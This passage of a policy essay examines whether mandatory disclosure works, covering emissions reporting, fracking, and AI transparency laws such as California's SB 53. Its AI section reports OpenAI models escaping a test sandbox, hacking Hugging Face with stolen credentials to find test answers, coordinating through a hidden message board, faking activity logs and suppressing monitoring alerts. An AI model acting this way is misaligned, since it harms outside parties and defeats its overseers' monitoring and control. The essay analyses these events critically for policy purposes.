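This is good evidence that companies will exploit a reporting threshold, but weaker evidence that the programme achieved nothing. The exempt plants are small. A company that cut emissions by 7 percent at a plant emitting a million tons and raised them by 56 percent at one emitting 20,000 would still emit almost 59,000 tons less in total. The company-wide estimate is also imprecise, because only about 7 percent of the company records come from firms without a reporting plant. However, the 7 percent cut at reporting plants may be partly due to cheap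 natural gas, which could have led large coal plants to move away from coal whether or not they had to report.

*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (Tan, Luo and Su, 2026) points to a similarly modest effect elsewhere. It examined reporting laws in 45 countries between 2000 and 2023 and found that emission intensity, meaning emissions relative to company size, fell by 7.5 percent. Emissions in the companies' supply chains also fell, which suggests that the companies did not simply shift the pollution to suppliers. But a growing company can lower its intensity while its total emissions rise.

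The details of a disclosure rule can determine whether it has a modest effect or none. Since 2021 the European Union has sorted investment funds into three categories by how they treat sustainability. *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026) found that this had little effect on where investors put their money or on how sustainable the funds' holdings were. Investors could already guess most of the information in the categories from the funds' names and stated aims. In an experiment, the current disclosures barely affected people's choices, though the researchers think a more intuitive version could do better.

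### Who applies the pressure

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a harder test of mandatory disclosure because most of the people it could hurt are not the driller's customers. Companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas, which leaves them with large amounts of toxic wastewater. Federal rules are minimal. From about 2010, many states made companies disclose the location and operator of each new well and the chemicals used in it. Sceptics doubted that this alone would make anyone drill more cleanly.

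Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied 154,324 wells in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. They used water samples from 2,209 watersheds (areas of land that each drain to a common outlet), so they did not have to rely on the companies' figures. Fracking wastewater contains high concentrations of four salts. After disclosure became mandatory, levels of these salts fell by 9 to 14 percent in watersheds with fracking compared with nearby watersheds without it, although the result for one salt, bromide, was generally not statistically significant.

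Several checks support the idea that disclosure was the cause. Salt levels did not fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional drilling, which the new rules did not cover. Salt levels normally spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces the most wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22 percent. Spills and leaks also became less likely. Companies drilled slightly fewer new wells, but the wells they drilled produced as much as before, so most of the improvement must have come from more careful work.

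The pressure seems to have come from people living nearby. Soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers covered fracking's environmental effects more often, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. Other differences between counties may help explain this, but the pattern fits the theory that public pressure acts as an implicit tax on pollution. A company that expects protests, bad press or a possible ban has a selfish reason to prevent spills, even if the spills would cost it little directly.

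This success depended on people who were ready to use the information. Randomised trials have tested whether voters or villagers act on facts that outsiders give them. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on seven trials in six countries, whose designs were coordinated under a project called Metaketa I. In Uganda, for example, voters received text messages about how well politicians ran their local governments. Across the trials, Dunning and colleagues found no evidence that typical nonpartisan campaigns influence how people vote, though some exploratory results suggest that campaigns could work better under certain conditions.

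Archon Fung, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, helped run another large trial. Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues (2021), in *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?*, studied 400 villages in Indonesia and Tanzania. In half of them, residents learned about problems in the care of mothers and newborns and planned their own ways to fix them. On average, the programme had no detectable effect on care.

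Results for Development, an organisation involved in the project, describes some of the obstacles. In one Tanzanian community, custom discouraged women from speaking in front of others, and husbands and wives disagreed strongly at a meeting about health. In Indonesia, a resident asked a village head to explain why families should support expectant mothers, and he was "not too pleased" to do so. Many of the villagers' plans failed before they could make a difference.

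These trials were about public services and elections rather than corporate pollution, and a short campaign may achieve less than a law that produces new information every year. But they are a reason not to assume that informed people will apply effective pressure. In the fracking counties, residents had a nearby target, groups they could join and newspapers that would print their complaints.

### When the harm is rare and worldwide

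Fracking was unusually well suited to disclosure. Monitoring stations could measure the pollution, companies had another chance to improve with every new well, and the people at risk lived nearby. The remedy was also cheap enough that companies could keep producing as much from each well. Almost none of these conditions would hold for a global catastrophe.

Data are even scarcer for catastrophes than they were for food poisoning. Suppose a technology carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and a disclosure law reduces it to 0.8 percent, the same 20 percent cut that Jin and Leslie reported for hospital admissions. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for fifty years would rise from about 61 to 67 percent. That improvement would be valuable, but nobody could learn from experience that the law had caused it. Detecting the effect by the usual statistical standards would take about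 35,000 years of records from a world with the law and as many from a world without it, even if both could recover from every catastrophe.

A regulator could instead make companies report smaller, more frequent events, much as Bonetti and colleagues measured salt in streams rather than illness in people. These events could include leaks of harmless microbes from a secure laboratory or attempts by an AI system to get around its restrictions. This would make disclosure much more useful, provided that the small events and the catastrophe have the same causes. But a laboratory might reduce its minor leaks without making deliberate theft any less likely, and its record would then look reassuring while the main danger remained.

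Disclosure also needs time to work. A driller that has a spill can take more care at the next well, but an irreversible disaster can't be followed by a safer attempt. To prevent one, people would have to act on warnings, which are easier to dispute than a measured rise in pollution.

Mandatory disclosure can have some effect even when the harm is spread across the world. Downar and colleagues expected companies to face weaker pressure over greenhouse gases than over local pollution, since each community suffers only a small share of the harm, yet companies that had to disclose their emissions still cut them by 8 percent. If disclosure reduced the chance of a catastrophe by the same proportion, however, a 5 percent risk would become a 4.6 percent risk. That would help, but few people would call the remaining risk tolerable.

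It is also unclear who would apply the pressure. A town can oppose a well on its outskirts, but most of the people a global catastrophe would kill have no vote where the developer operates, buy nothing from it and own none of its shares. They could gain influence through their own governments, but only if those governments can persuade or compel the developer's government to act.

Cost may be the greatest obstacle. Downar and colleagues calculate that the typical company in their sample could have cut its emissions by a tenth for €10 million a year, even at the very high price of €100 for each ton avoided. Power companies could switch fuels and drillers could stop spilling wastewater while still selling the same products. None of these studies found that publicity made a company abandon its most profitable project or let a rival overtake it. If the only way to avoid a catastrophe is to delay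 a technology for years, disclosure would have to lead companies to accept much greater costs than it has so far.

Disclosure might still help to bring about stronger rules. According to Yang and colleagues, this was the main goal of the American greenhouse gas reporting programme, whose data were meant to inform emission standards, a carbon tax or a trading scheme. By 2021 no binding federal limit had followed, and in September 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw most of the reporting requirements. One of the agency's reasons, quoted in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's comments on the proposal, was that it had not used most of the information to carry out other parts of the Clean Air Act.

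## Transparency rules for frontier AI and their effects

California's SB 53, the first American law to make AI developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, took effect in January 2026. Its record is short, and researchers needed years of data to judge the rules on greenhouse gases and fracking. Within seven months, however, AI models at OpenAI had escaped from a test and hacked another company. Legislators had named both hacking and loss of control among the dangers that led them to pass the law.

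### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to single out the most capable systems. Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a large developer must:

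1. Publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
2. Summarise its risk assessments in a public report whenever it releases a new frontier model.
3. Send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
4. Report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

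A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a specified type, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A model that helped a hundred unconnected thieves steal $20 million each would not meet this definition, even though the thefts would total $2 billion.

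The law also protects employees whose job includes managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It is now illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so the protection also covers these employees when they report that.

The public sees only part of what companies disclose. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised yearly accounts of the incidents and the whistleblowers' reports.

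The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company that barely counts as large, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, equivalent to a $100 fine for someone who earns $50,000. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the equivalent fine would be $2.50. Several violations could add up, but fines alone give a company little reason to delay a valuable model. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

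Under SB 53, a large developer risks a fine if it fails to report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework. Releasing a dangerous model is not itself grounds for a fine, because the law sets no level of risk that a framework must rule out. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. If a city let each restaurant write its own hygiene code and fined those that broke it, a restaurant that promised to check its fridges every hour would break its code by missing one check, while one that promised to check them "regularly" could hardly break it at all.

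### Audits and larger fines

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's SB 53 and made parts of it stricter. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The table adds the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check | Maximum fine |
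|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Applies to models with systemic risk | Officials can test models themselves | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

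Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. The auditor must see unredacted documents and can have no financial stake in the company. The company pays for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result, and it must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. However, the auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, so a company that wrote a weak framework and followed it could pass. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of auditors at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence.

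The European Union already requires more than disclosure from developers whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. These developers must also assess and reduce those risks, look for weaknesses through adversarial testing, and secure the models against cyberattack. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers that don't sign must meet the same obligations in another way.

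The EU had no power to enforce these obligations for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and test models. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The largest fine would cost the $20 billion company $600 million, equivalent to $1,500 for someone earning $50,000.

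The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets: one concerned the safety and security of models, reportedly including some of the most advanced, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October.

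Even a regulator with these powers may depend on the companies' own judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still decide much of what "safe" means, what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing. Suppose one company spends 20 hours trying to get a model to help with a pathogen and another spends 200. Both might report that they found no dangerous ability, but the second report would be much stronger evidence. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them.

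### Why California began with disclosure

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. He objected in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, the weaker law he signed a year later, also covers only models above a high threshold of computing power.

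The report that Newsom had asked Bommasani and colleagues to write came out between the two bills. It argued in general for laws that generate evidence, without endorsing any particular bill. Nobody yet has a rigorous science of testing AI models, and early policy choices can be hard to reverse. Companies know much more than legislators about what their models can do, so requiring them to share that knowledge should help legislators write better rules later. Bommasani and colleagues add that reports of harmful incidents might show that an existing agency has the authority to respond, or show where it needs more.

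Voluntary disclosure had also proved unreliable. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer pointed out that during those weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested its model for dangerous abilities at all. SB 53 now requires a report no later than a model's release.

A company can publish a report on time but disclose little in it. Critics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that improves a company's image without changing what it does. One independent analyst read OpenAI's published biological risk tests for o1-preview and couldn't tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, called most of their frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing".

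Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify" as a safeguard. Outside evaluators would check companies' claims, and the law would protect both those evaluators and whistleblowers. SB 53 adopted the whistleblower protection but very little of the verification. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and how much they were involved in testing each model, but it doesn't have to give them any particular access. California therefore tested a weaker policy than its experts had recommended.

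### The attack that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, so that the results would be accurate. It also confined them to a sandbox, cut off from the internet except for one service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to the test, and they used stolen credentials to break into its systems.

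Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a hidden message board where they could leave notes for one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if more than 50 people are hurt or the damage reaches $1 billion.

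One other category comes closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so a stricter regulator might have read the law as requiring a report.

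The public would have learned little from such a report anyway, because it would have been confidential. People know about the attack because Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI also let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what happened. Their investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Voluntary disclosure told the public much more than the law would have, but OpenAI set the limits on what it disclosed.

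Nobody knows how many similar cases remain secret. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models soon after OpenAI did. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying" with the law.

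### What the disclosure set in motion

OpenAI's announcement had the kind of consequences that defenders of transparency hope for. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, although it had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

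In September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors. One sets up a framework for auditing whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a public register of auditors with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). He also ordered state agencies to develop stronger safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order gave experts two months to recommend changes to state law. The ideas they were to consider included inspectors stationed inside AI companies, an emergency shutoff for frontier models and a definition of critical safety incidents that covers attacks like the one on Hugging Face (Random Lengths News, 2026, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*).

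This sequence is good evidence that news of a danger can lead to stronger rules, at least when the danger has already done some harm. It is weaker evidence for mandatory disclosure, since no transparency law produced the news. The problem of competition also remained. The Next Web quotes a Google DeepMind employee who called the escapes a wake-up call but still wanted the government to step in, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. The employee questioned whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

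### Enforcing promises that companies wrote themselves

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, saying that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group understood the framework to require that models with this rating have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the wording was ambiguous.

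If a company's safety framework makes a vague commitment, such as a promise to run checks "regularly", it is hard to tell whether the company has kept it. A court could decide what the commitment means, but only if California's attorney general brought a case, since nobody else can enforce SB 53. Until then, the company that wrote the commitment also provides the official interpretation of it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that Bonta accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither account mentions SB 53. Public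 nuisance and unfair competition law apply to businesses of every kind.

The older laws may also be more powerful. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has been open about what went wrong. The court has not yet ruled.

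Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. He also alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent enough. If he wins, voluntary disclosures will have helped hold a company to account. But other companies might conclude that publishing less is safer, which is a good reason to make such reports compulsory.

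### Promises to pause

Several developers once promised to stop work if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to KQED, the latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause as they approached certain red lines. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

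Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework. But it can remove the promise at any time by rewriting the framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The promise is therefore a weaker commitment than one the developer would need someone else's consent to change.

The law could encourage companies to withdraw promises. Before 2026 a company that broke its framework risked only its reputation. Now it also risks a fine, so a careful lawyer might advise it to promise less. But the fine is so small that this is probably a minor influence. Competition is a better explanation, because a company that promises to pause even if its competitors don't is agreeing to accept the worst result in either of the games described earlier.

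Disclosure still partly worked, because it let outsiders see that the promises had changed and criticise the companies for it. But rivals could see the change too, and in an assurance game, news of a withdrawn promise can lower a rival's trust enough to make it race when it would otherwise have held back. Secrecy would have been dishonest and would have left rivals relying on a promise that no longer existed. The developers lacked a way to make their promises depend on one another.

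### Anthropic's case for going further

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face became public, Amodei explained why he had come to see disclosure as a first step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with a legislative proposal from Anthropic, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become able to help people make biological weapons, but was much less sure what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Because of that uncertainty, the company argued at the time for gathering evidence through disclosure before writing rigid standards.

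Transparency rules also made political sense because most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary technology, perhaps comparable to the latest consumer app, and would not have accepted much more. Amodei writes of transparency laws and similar measures, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law on this reasoning.

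By June he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that AI could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wants AI to be regulated in a similar way to aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models.

Evidence from his own company's product persuaded him, and he did not need a disclosure law to learn about it. That doesn't refute his original argument, because legislators lacked his inside access. But it suggests that a striking demonstration may do more to change minds than a year of official filings.

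His argument also depends on the evidence arriving in time. If current trends continue for only a year or two, he expects AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worries that even policymakers who are now willing to act are at least a year behind. If he is right about the pace, the first Illinois audits, in 2028, could come after the systems that most need them. Yet he says it would be premature to design stricter controls now, even though AI may eventually need ones closer to those on nuclear materials. Someone who accepts his account of how policy fell behind could reasonably ask why waiting again would work better.

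Most defenders of California's approach see it as a beginning. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, told KQED that SB 53 is still a strong law but that his work isn't done. He also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that legislators never intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This argument is reasonable for minor incidents but weak for an attack by hundreds of agents that their developer had failed to contain.

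Newsom's office answered differently, saying the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, but only of the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the Hugging Face attack.

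## What information campaigns change in people

Legislators are more likely to pass stricter laws on AI if voters want them. People who favour public education hope it will lead voters to want such laws. A campaign could succeed by changing what people know, how worried they are, how they behave in their own lives, or which policies they support.

Knowledge, worry, private behavior and support for rules can each change without the others. A man may know that flying warms the climate, worry about it, fly to Spain every summer anyway, and vote for a tax on jet fuel. These choices are consistent, because giving up his holiday would be a large sacrifice that barely affected the climate, while the tax would change what everyone does. Similarly, a player in a prisoner's dilemma who would never cooperate alone still gains from a rule that makes both players cooperate. Support for rules therefore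 matters more for a global catastrophic risk than private habits do.

### The deficit model

Many campaigns rely on the "deficit model", the idea that people fail to act because they lack facts. If this model were right, people who understand more science would worry more about the dangers that worry scientists. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction on 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved mathematical word problems.

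People who did better in science and mathematics were slightly less concerned about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science and −0.09 for mathematics, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Values mattered much more. People who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance gave climate change an average risk of 3.15, while those who favoured equality and collective action gave it 7.4. Greater skill in science and mathematics went with slightly less concern in the first group and slightly more in the second, so the groups' most skilled members disagreed most. The same was true of nuclear power.

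Kahan and colleagues suggest that people have a selfish reason to believe what their friends believe. If a worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery worries about climate change, his colleagues may avoid him, and his opinion will not affect the climate. Understanding science well may just help him find reasons to agree with them. If so, public disagreement about a danger is also a coordination failure, because each person gains by fitting in but everyone suffers if society ignores the evidence.

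The study compared people at one point in time, and its quiz covered physics and biology, so it can't show what a lesson about the climate would do. But it is good evidence that Americans' disagreement about climate change was not simply a result of one side knowing less science.

Opinion on AI may not have hardened in this way. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's support for legal rules depended mainly on whether they thought existing regulation went far enough, not directly on their ideology. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it tended to know more about the European Union's rules, but support for regulation depended more on trust and perceived risk. Educators may therefore find it easier to teach the public about AI before views on it become a sign of political loyalty.

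### What moves behaviour

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on changing behaviour. It reviews meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on behaviours from vaccination to recycling.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an action are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. If 20 people in 100 would recycle anyway, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Programmes that try to increase knowledge multiply the odds by 1.11 on average, which would raise the number of recyclers to 22. Programmes that make the action easier multiply the odds by 4.89, which would raise it to 55.

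| What the programme tries to change | Average odds ratio | People who act, if 20 in 100 would anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and administrative penalties | 0.80 | 17 |
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 22 |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 26 |
| Perceptions of what others approve of | 1.53 | 28 |
| Emotions | 1.60 | 29 |
| Perceptions of what others do | 2.20 | 35 |
| Financial and other rewards | 2.47 | 38 |
| Practical and social support | 2.53 | 39 |
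| Access | 4.89 | 55 |

Giving people information or correcting misinformation hardly changed how many got vaccinated, but providing transport or nearby clinics doubled the number.

Surveys can make education look more effective than it is. People who know more about finance tend to handle money better, but the correlation drops from 0.29 to 0.09 when researchers measure the behaviour after the knowledge. One reason may be that people learn by doing. For example, buying shares gives someone a reason to read about them.

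The result for penalties seems to count against using laws instead of education. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that people may resist rules that restrict their freedom, but note that vaccine mandates succeeded in many places. They count taxes on alcohol as a change in access, and these had an odds ratio of 5.92. The review is about individuals, so it provides little evidence about how a company would respond to a fine. The rankings are also rough, because researchers tested different programmes on different behaviours.

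*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by testing 11 approaches side by side on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a dull task. For the task, participants searched pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page they completed.

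| Outcome | Most effective approach | Improvement over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points out of 100 |
| Support for policies | Writing to a member of a future generation | 2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1 percentage points |
| Trees planted | None | None |

People exposed to messages that provoked negative emotions were much more willing to share a post but planted fewer trees. Three other approaches also reduced planting, including the letter to a future generation. This may be because these approaches took the longest, leaving participants with less patience for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, which they had not planned to do, five of the 11 increased planting. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so the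 approaches had little room to raise it.

### From agreement to political action

When people can't avoid a danger by changing their own habits, the most useful things they can do are political, such as voting, protesting or writing to a legislator. Even very worried people often do none of these. *Role model narratives are underutilized in Instagram and TikTok climate action posts* cites survey figures showing that only 34 percent of Americans who are alarmed about the climate take part in activism, though 46 percent say they would be willing to.

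Facts may be better at changing opinions than at getting people to act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models talked to participants for an average of seven minutes about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, while a control group talked to an AI about something neutral.

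The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers compared eight strategies in the second experiment. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support for the petition, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A strategy that could combine all the others raised it by 23.7 points. In both experiments, the versions that people said taught them the most also changed attitudes the most, but they did not produce more signatures.

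Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. For people who already want nuclear disarmament, a link to the petition may be more useful than another statistic about warheads.

Facts can still be useful despite these results, since a rise of 16 points is large for a seven-minute conversation. But the participants were paid to listen, and signing takes very little effort. Campaigners would find it harder to hold the attention of people busy with something else, or to persuade them to give up a weekend for a march.

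*Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* found that people who received moral arguments took civic or political action on the climate at a 34 percent higher rate than the control group. The study defined action broadly, including looking up information and talking to others. The treated group recorded at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group.

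### Learning what other people think

People who already understand a danger may still benefit from learning what others think about it. In 2024 the economist Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69 percent would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but that people on average thought only 43 percent of others in their country would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, when most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't.

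Correcting this mistake would be enough to change a player's choice in the assurance game described earlier, where restraint is the better option if the other player is more than 50 percent likely to restrain. A player who expected restraint from 43 percent of others would race, but would hold back after learning that the true figure was 69 percent.

An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows this happening outside a game. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that 87 percent of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told half of them the true figure, then offered all of them a choice between a gift card and help finding a job for their wives. Of the men who heard the figure, 32 percent chose the job help, compared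 with 23 percent of the others. Months later, about 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

Fear of disapproval was part of what held these men back, and the news removed much of it. News about others' views may do less when the action requires a sacrifice. If everyone else stops flying, the man who goes to Spain every summer may feel embarrassed, but he enjoys his holiday as much as before and one more passenger makes almost no difference to the climate, so he is still in a prisoner's dilemma. In the 63-country study, the researchers found that correcting people's mistakes about others' views increased tree planting only when the analysis adjusted for time.

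In Albarracín and colleagues' review, people also responded more, on average, to what others do than to what others approve of. This is a problem for a new cause, because its supporters can truthfully advertise widespread approval long before they can advertise widespread action. And if people overestimate how much support a cause has, telling them the truth could discourage them.

It also matters whether people know that others have received the same information. If a government wrote privately to every citizen that 69 percent would contribute, each would know the figure but might assume that the neighbours had not read their letters. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies and other public events solve this problem by creating common knowledge, because everyone in the crowd sees the message and sees that the others see it. Chwe points out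 that advertisers during the Super Bowl, America's most-watched television event, have often sold things that people want only if others want them too. For example, Apple introduced the Macintosh there in 1984. A computer was more useful if many people bought the same kind, because companies would then write more software for it.

A televised hearing on a dangerous technology could therefore do more than a leaflet with the same facts, even if it reached fewer people. It would help most among citizens who are reluctant to speak up first, and less between rival developers, who have reason to doubt each other's promises.

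### Messages about AI risk

Messages about catastrophic AI risk can increase concern, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reported on a talk and conversation at Harvard about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the effect on the general public is probably smaller.

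Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the dangers of AI to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. However, a warning about jobs could lead people to support retraining schemes without helping to prevent a catastrophe.

Randomised experiments give better evidence of how warnings about extinction affect ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically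 significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

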